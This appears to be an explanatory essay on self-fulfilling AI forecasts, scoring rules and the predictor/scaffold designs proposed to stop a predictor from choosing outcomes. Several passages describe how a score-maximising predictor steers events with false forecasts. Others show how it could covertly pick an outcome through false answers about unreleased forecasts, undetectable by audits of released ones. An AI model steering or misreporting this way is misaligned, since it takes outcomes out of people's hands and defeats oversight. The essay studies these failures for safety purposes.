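# Letting people choose among self-fulfilling AI forecasts

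## Forecasts that change what they predict, and why several can be correct

Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about the event it predicts, while publishing a self-defeating one helps to prevent it. Both effects arise when people act on a forecast. For example, a warning that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money, and a report that a road is clear can attract enough drivers to fill it. Economists, sociologists and philosophers argued over such cases for much of the twentieth century, mostly because they wondered whether social science could make public predictions. Machine learning researchers later took up the subject under the name "performative prediction".

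It has since become relevant to AI safety. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions about the world and have no goals of their own. But if several different answers would each come true once announced, a system that gives one of them also determines what happens. Proposals for taking that choice away from the predictor (the trained model that estimates the probabilities) vary widely. Armstrong and O'Rorke, for instance, would have it forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer. The problem these proposals all address follows from fairly elementary mathematics.

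### Forecasts that shift the odds

A forecast can count as self-fulfilling without guaranteeing its own truth. Philosophers of science once required that publishing the forecast be enough to bring about the predicted event. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objected that hardly any forecast in the social sciences would then qualify. In his counterexample, an election between Smith and Jones, Smith leads by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins fall his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. If an analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, eighteen people who had planned to stay at home vote for him, and Smith then needs all ten coins. Publication raises Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1 per cent to over 99.9 per cent without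 making his victory certain. Kopec therefore calls a forecast weakly self-fulfilling if publishing it raises the probability of the predicted event, and weakly self-frustrating if publishing it lowers that probability.

The baseline is the probability that holds when nobody announces a forecast, here 1 in 1,024 for Jones. An analyst who keeps her forecast private can use the baseline and be right, but announcing it can change the probability and make the forecast wrong.

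### The theorem of 1954

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Two replies appeared in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used the price of a commodity as its case. Herbert Simon used elections, where a published poll may add to the leader's support (a bandwagon effect) or to the runner-up's (an underdog effect). According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, it is still disputed which effect normally prevails, but Simon's proof works for either.

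Let g(q) be the probability that the event happens if somebody announces the forecast q. This is the reaction function, and it accounts for everything people do in response to the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted, that is, if g(q) = q. Such a value is a fixed point of g.

If g is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump, then at least one forecast q satisfies g(q) = q. The gap g(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0, since no probability is below 0, and it cannot be positive at q = 1, since no probability exceeds 1. Because the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere from q = 0 to q = 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate the argument with an impossible puzzle, which is to join a point on the left edge of a square to a point on the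 right edge without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts over three or more outcomes.

Even self-defeating forecasts usually have a correct version. If announcing a clear road fills it and announcing a jam empties it, some forecast in between draws exactly the traffic it predicts. Grunberg restated the result in much this form decades later in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986).

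Without continuity, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose an event is sure to happen if the announced forecast is below one half and sure not to happen otherwise. No single number is then correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can get round this by randomising. In the example, she could toss a coin to choose between a figure just under one half and a figure just over it. Her forecasts would then average one half, and the event would happen half the time. Perdomo's guarantee concerns averages of this sort, over a chosen collection of statistical tests, and doesn't require continuity. He also observes that the 1954 papers left open how to find the correct forecast. His method learns it from experience, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of forecasts and outcomes observed,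 so it suits a hospital with thousands of patients better than a question that comes up once.

Finding the correct forecast by reasoning takes a great deal of knowledge. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that the correct forecast is different for each degree of belief. He concludes that public forecasters may never learn this function. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

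### Why there can be more than one

The argument about the gap guarantees at least one crossing of the diagonal but doesn't limit the number, which depends on the slope of g. If g falls as q rises, as with the road, there is exactly one crossing. Between any two fixed points, the average slope of g is exactly 1, so there can be several correct forecasts only if, over some range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the probability by at least one point.

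Palacio-Vera calls the people who produce these different slopes "hermits" and "trackers." Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. A population of trackers can sustain whatever expectation it starts with, so a forecaster can choose among several forecasts that would each prove correct.

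### A startup with three correct forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A founder asks a predictor how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and the money that arrives and the effort that everyone puts in depend on it. The reaction function is

g(q) = q + (q − 0.1)(q − 0.8)(q − 0.9)(αq + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

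The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The remaining factor, αq + β, is negative for every forecast between 0 and 1, so it adds no others in that range. The curve rises steadily from g(0) = 0.05 to g(1) = 0.95, so even a forecast of certain failure or certain success has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Heitzig puts the baseline, the chance of success if the predictor gives no answer, at 0.4.

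If the predictor announces a 0.1 chance of success, nine in ten such startups fail, and if it announces 0.9, nine in ten succeed. Both forecasts are correct, and nothing in the founder's question favours one over the other. Choosing which self-consistent forecast to announce, and so which outcome occurs, can be called outcome selection. Heitzig objects to the discretion this involves, because a capable system could learn to use it to bring about outcomes it happened to favour. He proposes instead to report a set of values determined by a rule fixed in advance.

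The three fixed points behave very differently under repetition. Suppose somebody tries 0.5, works out what probability would follow, tries that number instead, and carries on. The first step is

g(0.5) = 0.5 + (0.4)(−0.3)(−0.4)(−1.736) ≈ 0.417.

Feeding 0.417 back in gives 0.325, then 0.241, 0.179, 0.141, 0.121, 0.110 and 0.105, approaching 0.1. Starting from 0.85, the forecast rises slowly toward 0.9, passing through 0.855, 0.859 and 0.864 and reaching 0.888 after ten rounds. A forecast of exactly 0.8 does not change, but 0.79 falls to 0.788 and 0.81 rises to 0.812, and both keep moving away from 0.8.

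The slope of g at a fixed point determines whether the point is stable, because each round multiplies a small distance from it by roughly that slope. Heitzig gives slopes of about 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.79 at 0.9. Both are below 1, so the distance shrinks and these fixed points are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so the distance grows and the fixed point is unstable. Every starting forecast below 0.8 ends at 0.1 and every one above it ends at 0.9. These two ranges are the basins of the two stable fixed points. The baseline of 0.4 lies in the lower basin, so a well-meaning analyst who started with the startup's chances without any forecast, and then corrected for each reaction in turn, would bring the company's chances down to 0.1.

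Repetition of this kind can happen in public, as when a pollster publishes every week, or in private. If a predictor can answer what-if-announced queries, which ask "if we announced q, how likely would the event be?", an ordinary program can run through the whole sequence before anyone outside sees a forecast.

Between 0.8 and 0.9, the curve runs so close to the diagonal that any forecast in that range is wrong by less than half a percentage point. An auditor comparing announced forecasts of 0.85 with the outcomes would need about twenty thousand comparable startups to detect that 0.85 is not a fixed point.

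### What a score-maximising predictor would announce

One might hope that training settles the matter, since training rewards accuracy. The reward takes the form of a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast according to what then happens. A scoring rule is proper if honesty maximises the expected reward when the forecast has no influence on events. Squared error is the standard example: the penalty is (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. For an event with a fixed probability r, the expected penalty works out at

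(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The part r(1 − r) measures how unpredictable the event is. The forecaster cannot touch it, so the best policy is to announce q = r. Once the forecast has influence, g(q) takes the place of r:

(q − g(q))² + g(q)(1 − g(q)).

Now the unpredictability depends on the announcement as well. In the startup example the figures are as follows.

| Announced forecast q | Probability of success that follows | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected squared error |
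|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

At a fixed point the inaccuracy term is zero and the expected squared error is q(1 − q). This is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a company that usually fails gets the same score as one that usually succeeds. The forecast of 0.8 is just as accurate, but its expected squared error is 0.16, nearly twice as large. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still have the largest squared error of all the alternatives. For example, if every announced probability came exactly true, announcing one half would be perfectly accurate but would make the outcome a coin toss, with the largest possible expected squared error, 0.25.

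A predictor that only minimises expected squared error would announce 0 or 1, which score equally well and better than any forecast between them, including the three honest ones. Announcing 0 is false, since the startup then succeeds with probability 0.05, but this inaccuracy adds only 0.0025 to the expected squared error, and making the outcome more predictable reduces the error by many times that amount. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means moving the world to where it is easier to fit. A predictor that announces 0, and so makes the startup more likely to fail, is steering.

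The tie between 0 and 1 depends on the scoring formula, and the logarithmic rule breaks it. Under this rule, which developers use in training large language models, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The best announcement is about 0.975, after which the startup succeeds with probability 0.944. The expected penalty is 0.232 for that announcement, 0.255 for the best pessimistic one (about 0.02), and 0.325 for either 0.1 or 0.9. The choice between two respectable formulas, which nobody made with the founder in mind, can therefore determine whether her startup succeeds.

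### How far from the truth the best score can lie

The startup example is not unusual. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score when forecasts have no influence. For each such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a reaction function that has that probability as its only fixed point but gives some other forecast a higher expected score. The function's slope stays below 1, so this happens even where the forecast's influence is weak and only one correct answer exists. The paper also shows that if one draws smooth reaction functions at random, under fairly mild conditions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and optimal.

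A reaction function of the kind they use in their simulations shows the mechanism. Let g(q) = 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7). Only 0.7 is self-consistent, and its expected squared error is 0.21. Announcing 0.8 lifts the probability to 0.725 and brings the error down to 0.205. The announcement overstates the truth by seven and a half percentage points and still wins. At the best announcement the last bit of steering gains exactly what the last bit of inaccuracy costs, which for squared error gives

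q − g(q) = g′(q)(q − ½),

where g′(q) is the slope of g at q. The misstatement vanishes only if the slope is zero there or the forecast is exactly one half.

Economists have found a different answer to a related problem. In *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who minimises squared error gives an unbiased forecast if they know exactly how a policymaker will react, but uncertainty about the reaction introduces bias. For a yes-or-no event, perfect knowledge of the reaction does not remove the bias, probably because the event's probability also determines its variance, so a forecast that changes the probability also changes the variance.

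The equation above implies that if the slope of g never exceeds L in size, a predictor that minimises squared error misstates a yes-or-no probability by at most L/2. (Oesterheld and colleagues write the bound as L/√2 because they measure the distance between whole probability vectors.) If L is below 1, the announcement also lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of the only fixed point. With a slope of at most 0.1, the error is at most five percentage points, and in the simulations the worst cases reach the bounds for slopes up to 0.5. With five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear reactions, the announcement was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy models, and real reactions are unlikely to be linear. The bounds help little in the startup example, because the slope reaches about 1.3 and there is no single fixed point.

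For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential scoring rules that make the misstatement as small as one likes. But the stakes then vary wildly, so the rule may penalize a small error near two thirds vastly more than the same error near one half. Every rule that achieves a small enough bound has such uneven stakes, and a model trained on one might well forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

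Perfect honesty would not remove outcome selection either. At a fixed point, the expected score under any strictly proper rule is a convex function of the forecast, so the best-scoring of several fixed points is always the highest or the lowest. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces probability q, the probability of a run becomes g(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9). The expected squared error is 0.09 both at the lowest fixed point, 0.1, where the bank probably survives, and at the highest, 0.9, where it probably does not. Across all possible announcements, the error is lowest, at 0.054, when the AI announces that a run is certain, and a run then follows with probability 0.946.

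The discussion so far assumes a predictor that accounts for its own influence when it chooses a forecast, but training may not produce one. Oesterheld and colleagues also examine procedures that adjust the forecast as if the outcome probabilities were fixed, observe the new probabilities, and adjust again. Under suitable conditions these procedures reach fixed points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar theorem for repeated retraining, which converges to a single stable point from any start if people's reactions are weak enough. For one forecast under squared error, retraining is the same process that moved 0.5 down to 0.1 and 0.85 up towards 0.9 in the startup example, where the reactions are too strong for the theorem to apply. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a predictor could be safer because it reports honestly and does not select a fixed point to serve any goal. The point it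 reaches depends instead on contingent facts such as its starting point, so whoever sets the starting point could determine which forecast the founder receives.

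## Two tests for a design: where the choice is made and what the answer is worth

If the predictor chooses among correct forecasts, the founder's prospects may depend on a scoring formula or on where training happened to start. A design that moves the choice elsewhere should pass two tests: the predictor must actually lose the choice, and the founder must still get a useful answer. The second test is needed because a system that refused every question would pass the first without helping her.

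### Influence and discretion

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They concede that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its readers. For instance, a system that aimed for long-run accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. A subtler problem remains for a system that just tries to answer each question correctly. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the system is in effect free to choose which one to give.

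A predictor has influence if people act on its answers. It has discretion if it could have given a different, equally correct answer that would have led to a different outcome. Under the reaction function g(q) = 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7), for example, the announcement affects the probability, but only 0.7 is self-consistent, so an honest predictor has influence but no discretion. In the startup example it has both. Heitzig would remove only the discretion and keep the influence, since people consult a predictor so that they can act on what they learn.

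The first test is whether the predictor could have caused a different announcement without any released forecast turning out wrong. If it could, the predictor is still making the choice.

Bengio and colleagues also insist that every question should have exactly one valid probability, because if several were valid, a hidden goal could shape the answer. The case they analyse in detail is a question with an impossible premise. The probability of an event given some premise is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. Their remedy is to exclude contradictory questions.

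That remedy doesn't apply to the founder's question, which contains no contradiction and has three correct answers only because her investors will read the reply. For self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the system about a world in which its answer has no effect. They would also restart the system for each question, with no memory of earlier ones. Restarting makes it harder for the system to pursue a plan across many answers, but it can still choose among the correct answers to a single question.

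### Separating the predictor from the program that answers

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio led the team that developed it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. The system has two parts. The trained predictor estimates probabilities but never publishes anything. The scaffold, an ordinary program around it, queries the predictor and selects which number to release, if any.

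Before it releases a number, the scaffold can ask what would follow. It puts a what-if-announced query, which Bengio's team write as

Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

Here y is the event, x is the background information, and Q is the predictor's estimate. "Do" marks an intervention, in which somebody sets the announcement from outside.

The marking matters because announcements are also evidence. Suppose that past forecasters announced 0.9 mostly for startups with strong products. A predictor given a 0.9 announcement for this founder might infer that her product is strong, and raise its forecast for that reason alone. Marking the announcement as an intervention blocks this inference. The predictor may still revise its estimate of what investors will do next, but not its estimates of the product or anything else in the past.

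A released forecast should then satisfy the consistency condition

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

This has the same form as g(q) = q, with the predictor's estimate of people's reaction standing in for the reaction itself.

Bengio's team argue that the existence of several solutions is then a problem only for the scaffold. Each query to the predictor has one correct answer. In the startup example, the answer is 0.1 if 0.1 is announced, 0.417 if 0.5 is announced, and 0.9 if 0.9 is announced. Three solutions appear only when the scaffold compares the answers to find numbers that reproduce themselves. It then selects among them using explicit, audited criteria. If no number reproduces itself, the scaffold can release one that comes close. This arrangement is attractive because a person can read the scaffold's code line by line, which nobody can do with the weights of a large neural network.

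The division would achieve little if training rewarded the predictor for what its released forecasts brought about. Bengio's team therefore fix the dataset before a training run begins. Neither the run nor the choice among saved versions of the model may reward, penalise or rank a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. The predictor may still have to reason about a chain of events that includes its own released answer. In that case, training treats that answer as given and passes no correction back through it to the predictor. Outcomes observed later may be added to the dataset for a future run as ordinary records of what happened.

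### A random walk in which every forecast comes true

Removing the explicit rewards may not remove every tendency to favour one outcome over another. Bengio's team therefore define a property that an honest predictor should have, called consequence-invariance. It concerns relabellings of the possible futures in which each takes the place of another, but the past and every prior probability stay the same. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it answers each question exactly as it answers the relabelled version. It may treat two futures differently because the evidence makes one more likely, but never merely because of which future it is.

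An ideal Bayesian predictor has this property automatically, because its answers depend only on its prior probabilities and the data, and the relabelling changes neither. A predictor that gives the same number for every question also has it, so the property doesn't guarantee accuracy. A real predictor will almost certainly lack it when training starts. Bengio's team therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must not favour a predictor over its relabelled version. They admit that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

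Their main example is a marker that moves along the whole numbers, one step right or left at a time. For simplicity, let it start at zero. Before each step the scaffold publishes a probability q that the marker will go right. A random number between 0 and 1 then decides the matter: the marker goes right if the number is below q, and left otherwise. Forecasts below 1/4 have the same effect as 1/4, and forecasts above 3/4 have the same effect as 3/4. It follows that g(q) = q for every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4, so all of them are self-consistent. (The formula as printed has the inequality the other way round. The marker would then go right with probability 1 − q, and one half would be the only self-consistent forecast, so the example needs the version given here.)

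A predictor with this much slack can move the marker almost anywhere. Suppose it forecasts 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10, 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and 1/2 at 10 itself. The marker drifts towards 10 at an average of half a step per move and gets there after about 20 moves. The probability that it is exactly at 10 after 100 moves is about two thirds. If the predictor always forecast 1/2, that probability would be about 5 per cent. Each forecast still gives exactly the right probability for the next step.

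Consequence-invariance rules out the policy of steering to 10. Relabelling the whole future by reflecting it about zero swaps right with left and a forecast of q with one of 1 − q, but preserves all the probabilities. An invariant predictor's pull towards 10 from any position must therefore equal its pull towards −10 from the mirror-image position. If it forecasts 0.7 at position 3, it must forecast 0.3 at −3, and at zero it must forecast one half. Steering to 10 breaks this rule because it requires a forecast of 3/4 at both 3 and −3.

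Bengio's team state two limits to this protection. First, the reflection leaves zero where it is, so an invariant predictor can still steer the marker to zero from both sides. (It could also drive the marker away from zero on both sides, and the marker would then be equally likely to run off to the right or the left.) Second, the protection grows with the number of rival outcomes that the relabellings treat as interchangeable, provided that the predictor's language can express them. The team call this a critical caveat that they do not analyse. If an outcome must be exactly as likely as each of its rivals, and only one of them can happen, then its probability cannot exceed one half with one rival, or one in a hundred with ninety-nine.

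In a second example from the same team, added randomness supplies the rivals. The marker now moves round a circle, and a random offset sets its starting point. Rotating the circle preserves all the probabilities, so an invariant predictor must give the same forecast at every position and cannot drive the marker towards any one of them.

Invariance also depends on the prior, as Bengio's team note in a footnote. The reflection preserves probabilities only if the predictor began by treating all the forecasts it might release as equally likely. If the prior had assigned probability 1 to the scaffold releasing one particular set of self-consistent forecasts, a predictor that followed that prior would also count as invariant, even if that set led the marker to 10. The team conclude that any definition of invariance the honest predictor satisfies must depend on the prior.

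The startup lacks the symmetry of the random walk. Swapping success and failure would turn the self-consistent forecast of 0.8 into one of 0.2, but announcing 0.2 gives a success rate of about 0.15, so the swap does not preserve the probabilities. The framework also allows relabellings that swap self-consistent forecasts of equal prior probability. Whether these would protect the founder depends on the prior probabilities of announcing 0.1 and 0.9, which need not be equal.

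### How the choice can return to the predictor

The scaffold chooses among forecasts, but it relies on the predictor's estimates of what would happen if each were announced. It queries the predictor about many possible announcements and releases one. Only the released forecast can be compared with what happens, and nobody finds out what would have followed the others.

Suppose that the predictor in the startup example understates the chance of success by half a percentage point whenever the scaffold queries it about a forecast from 0.8 to 0.9. The true curve rises at most 0.46 percentage points above the diagonal in that range, so the reported curve stays below the diagonal there, and 0.8 and 0.9 no longer appear as solutions. The scaffold finds only 0.1 and releases it. One in ten such startups then succeeds, as forecast. The predictor has selected the outcome through false answers about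 forecasts that were never released, so no record of released forecasts would expose it.

An honest predictor with a small error would do the same damage by accident. Such a predictor is far more likely to eliminate the founder's good outcome than her bad one. To eliminate the bad outcome, 0.1, it would have to overstate the chance of success by more than nine percentage points when asked about a forecast near 0.4.

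Better training may help with these unobserved answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports a way to reward honesty in conditional predictions, but so far only in a toy environment. Bengio's team suggest staging small cases of self-fulfilling prediction and adding the results to the training data, so that the predictor learns to treat announcements as interventions.

They also give a general argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Among randomly initialised predictors with a similar training loss, some fraction would be dangerous. They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most the largest such fraction, multiplied by a factor for how strongly training concentrates on dangerous predictors. They expect the fraction to be tiny for harms that need many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a chatbot's replies,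 and a severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

The founder can take little comfort from the illustration. Bengio's team argue about harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, whereas her outcome can depend on half a percentage point in the answers to a single question. The same error could also affect thousands of founders without thousands of independent accidents, since one slight bias in how the model estimates investors' confidence could cause every case.

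Training on the outcomes of released forecasts hands the choice back more directly. Oesterheld and colleagues found an incentive to misstate forecasts, and it can arise whenever a developer grades released forecasts against what happened, even if every training run uses a fixed dataset. Suppose a developer has two finished versions of a model and tries both on many startups like the founder's. One announces 0.1, which is self-consistent, and the other announces 0, which is false but has the lower average squared error. A developer who cares only about accuracy keeps the second version, and so selects for steering even though neither version was trained to steer.

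This is why the 2026 framework extends its ban to the choice among saved versions. But the ban binds only the developer, and customers who subscribed to whichever forecasting service had the best record would apply the same selection. Oesterheld and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much computing power a system whose forecasts affect events would use to improve its ability to influence the world.

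Adding later outcomes to a future dataset, as the framework allows, is safer than grading a predictor on them, because the next predictor only has to learn what followed each announcement. But if the scaffold released 0.1 every time, the records would include no outcomes that followed an announcement of 0.9, so the next predictor's answers about 0.9 would be as hard to check as its predecessor's.

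People can also lose the choice during the search for candidates, since they can't choose a forecast that the search missed. For a single yes-or-no question, a scaffold can query every forecast from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which takes 101 queries. A coarser search might try only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the startup example, the resulting probability is above the forecast at 0 and below it at the other four, so the coarser search would indicate a single crossing and miss the one at 0.9.

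Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as questions become more complex. At a spacing of one percentage point, there are about 4.6 million possible forecasts for five outcomes and more than four trillion for ten. If the answer consists of sentences, it is unclear what an exhaustive search would mean. Without exhaustive search, the scaffold has to start from candidates that something else proposes, most obviously the predictor or another trained model. Suppose the scaffold takes the predictor's first guess about the startup and corrects it repeatedly. A first guess of 0.79 leads to 0.1, while a first guess of 0.81 leads to 0.9. The scaffold follows its rule in both cases, but the predictor's first guess determines the choice.

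### What a correct answer is worth

Suppose a design closed all these gaps and gave the founder a forecast of 0.1. The forecast would be honest and the predictor would not have picked it, but her company would probably fail. Announcing 0.9 would be just as accurate and far more valuable to her, though a rival firm might prefer 0.1. The value of a forecast, unlike its accuracy, depends on who is asking and why.

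Researchers who study incentives for forecasters often set this difference aside. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that they take a simple view of safety, in which incentives to predict honestly are good and other incentives are problematic. That view works for testing whether a scoring rule rewards falsehood, but it gives no way to rank a forecast of 0.1 against one of 0.9, because both are honest.

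Two terms from Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 framework help to separate the issues. A predictor is performatively stable if no rival from a chosen class of predictors would have scored better on the events that followed the predictor's own forecasts. It is performatively optimal if no rival would score better when each is scored on the events that follow its own forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event, let R(a, b) be the expected squared error of forecast a when people have heard forecast b. Then q is stable if R(q, q) ≤ R(a, q) for every rival forecast a, and optimal if R(q, q) ≤ R(a, a) for every a.

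The startup example shows how much the two can differ. After an announcement of 0.1, one in ten such startups succeeds, so the forecast has an expected squared error of 0.09. On the same events, the expected error would be 0.10 for a forecast of 0 and 0.73 for a forecast of 0.9. Anyone who compared the three on the resulting data would keep 0.1, so it is stable. But this comparison holds the events fixed. If the founder and her investors had heard 0, the expected error would have been 0.05, and if they had heard 0.9, it would have been 0.09 rather than 0.73.

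Performative stability differs from the stability of a fixed point under repeated re-forecasting. The forecast of 0.8 is an unstable fixed point, but it is performatively stable because no other forecast better fits the events that follow when 0.8 is published. For a single yes-or-no event under squared error, a forecast is performatively stable against every rival exactly when it is self-consistent. The startup's performatively optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, and neither is self-consistent.

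Perdomo's 2025 theorem concerns the honest side of this divide. To find accurate forecasts efficiently, he starts from existing algorithms that issue forecasts one after another and keep their average error small on each of a collection of tests. A test might compare forecasts of heart disease with what happened among smokers over sixty, or among patients whose forecast exceeded one half. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, so it also holds when people react to the forecasts. Perdomo shows how to turn such an algorithm into a single randomised predictor with the same guarantee. According to him, the 1954 papers considered only the simplest test, whether the average forecast matches the average outcome.

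In the informal version of the theorem, the remaining error has one part that comes from the algorithm and another that comes from sampling. The sampling part is

√((log N + log(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of observed cases, N is the number of tests, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 patients, 1,000 tests and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about three percentage points. With the founder's one startup it comes to more than 1, which is no guarantee at all.

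Even where the guarantee holds, comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that a predictor was accurate, but not who chose the outcomes. If the forecasts pass all the tests, those tests can't distinguish the actual outcomes from ones drawn at random from the forecasts. Perdomo remarks that an observer might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence on events. The steered random walk would give this impression.

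Accuracy does not make the forecasts desirable either. The accurate forecasts that Perdomo found to have the largest squared error also explain none of the variation in people's outcomes. Suppose a school tells teachers each pupil's chance of passing an exam, and each pupil then passes with exactly the announced probability. If the school announces one half for everyone, the forecasts are accurate but useless for telling apart the pupils who pass and those who fail.

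Choosing the performatively optimal forecast would remove the uncertainty without making the result any better for the pupils. If the school announced certain success for everyone, everyone would pass, and if it announced certain failure, everyone would fail. It could also announce success for pupils with surnames in the first half of the alphabet and failure for the rest. All three policies are honest, since each announcement comes true, and all three have zero error, so minimising error gives no basis for choosing among them.

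Perdomo thinks part of the solution is to reconsider what prediction is for and build that goal into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A developer could replace squared error with a loss that is lower when a startup succeeds. In the founder's case, a predictor that minimised this loss would announce certain success, which would raise her chance to 0.95, the highest that any single-number forecast can produce. The forecast would overstate her chance by five percentage points and, more importantly, the developer would have trained the predictor to select outcomes, which the first test forbids. If the predictor is to have no preference among outcomes, someone else has to supply the reason for announcing 0.9 rather than 0.1, and they can do so only if the search has found both forecasts.

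## Listing every self-consistent forecast for people to choose from

The founder wants her company to succeed, so she prefers 0.9 to 0.1. The simplest way to use that preference is to show her every self-consistent forecast and let her pick one. The predictor then answers only what-if-announced queries, an ordinary program compiles the list, and a person selects the outcome. If the list is complete and honest, the design passes both tests because the predictor no longer makes the choice and the founder gets an accurate forecast that also serves her. Most of the problems arise because realistic lists are long and people react to a list as well as to a number.

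### From queries to a list

For a yes-or-no question, the procedure has six steps.

1. The scaffold asks the predictor what would follow each announcement on a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
2. It subtracts each forecast from the probability that would follow it. If g is continuous, a self-consistent forecast lies wherever this gap is zero or changes sign between neighbouring grid points. The scaffold then keeps halving the interval. Seven more queries narrow an interval of 0.01 to less than 0.0001.
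3. It estimates the slope of g at each solution from the answers on either side, and marks the solution as stable if the slope lies between −1 and 1.
4. It asks further what-if-announced queries about each solution, to describe the world that would come with it.
5. People read the list and choose an entry.
6. The scaffold publishes the chosen forecast and nothing else.

In the startup example, the founder would see something like this:

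| Announcement | Chance of success that follows | Stable? | How far the forecast can slip before re-forecasting leads elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | Up to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | No | Not at all |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Down to 0.8 |
| None | 0.4 | – | – |

The last row belongs on the list because the founder can also ask for no forecast. If investors infer nothing from the silence, her company keeps its baseline chance of 0.4, four times its chance after a forecast of 0.1.

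Even a fine grid can miss two solutions that lie between neighbouring points, because the gap changes sign twice and so has the same sign at both points. Repeated re-forecasting from a single start does worse, since it finds at most one fixed point, and it finds 0.8 only if it starts there.

Step 4 uses the same scaffold, which keeps the announcement in the query but changes the event. For instance, the query could be how likely the company would be to employ fifty people in two years if we announced 0.9. An online essay, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, mentions in passing that people may be able to avoid an unwanted outcome if the forecast is detailed enough to show how it would come about. However, the predictor supplies the descriptions as well as the numbers, so false or omitted entries could still sway the choice.

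### Where the idea comes from

The framework that Bengio's team developed already includes a search for candidates, and the scaffold selects among them by audited criteria. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out the mathematics, gives examples of acceptable criteria, such as how nearly a forecast reproduces itself and a lower predicted probability of some harmful event. A program can apply both criteria without showing the candidates to anyone.

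Heitzig says the framework hands this step to "audited human judgement". This description goes further than the framework's own examples, in which people write the criteria and name the harmful event but need not see a list of forecasts.

Heitzig's own proposal is to report a set of probabilities. This resembles a list in one respect, because one version of his rule produces the smallest suitable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the startup, that set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. He also allows readers to act as though any part of the set had been the whole answer, but he uses this to test the set, which must still contain whatever probability results. He doesn't ask readers to choose an outcome, and the rule alone determines what the system publishes.

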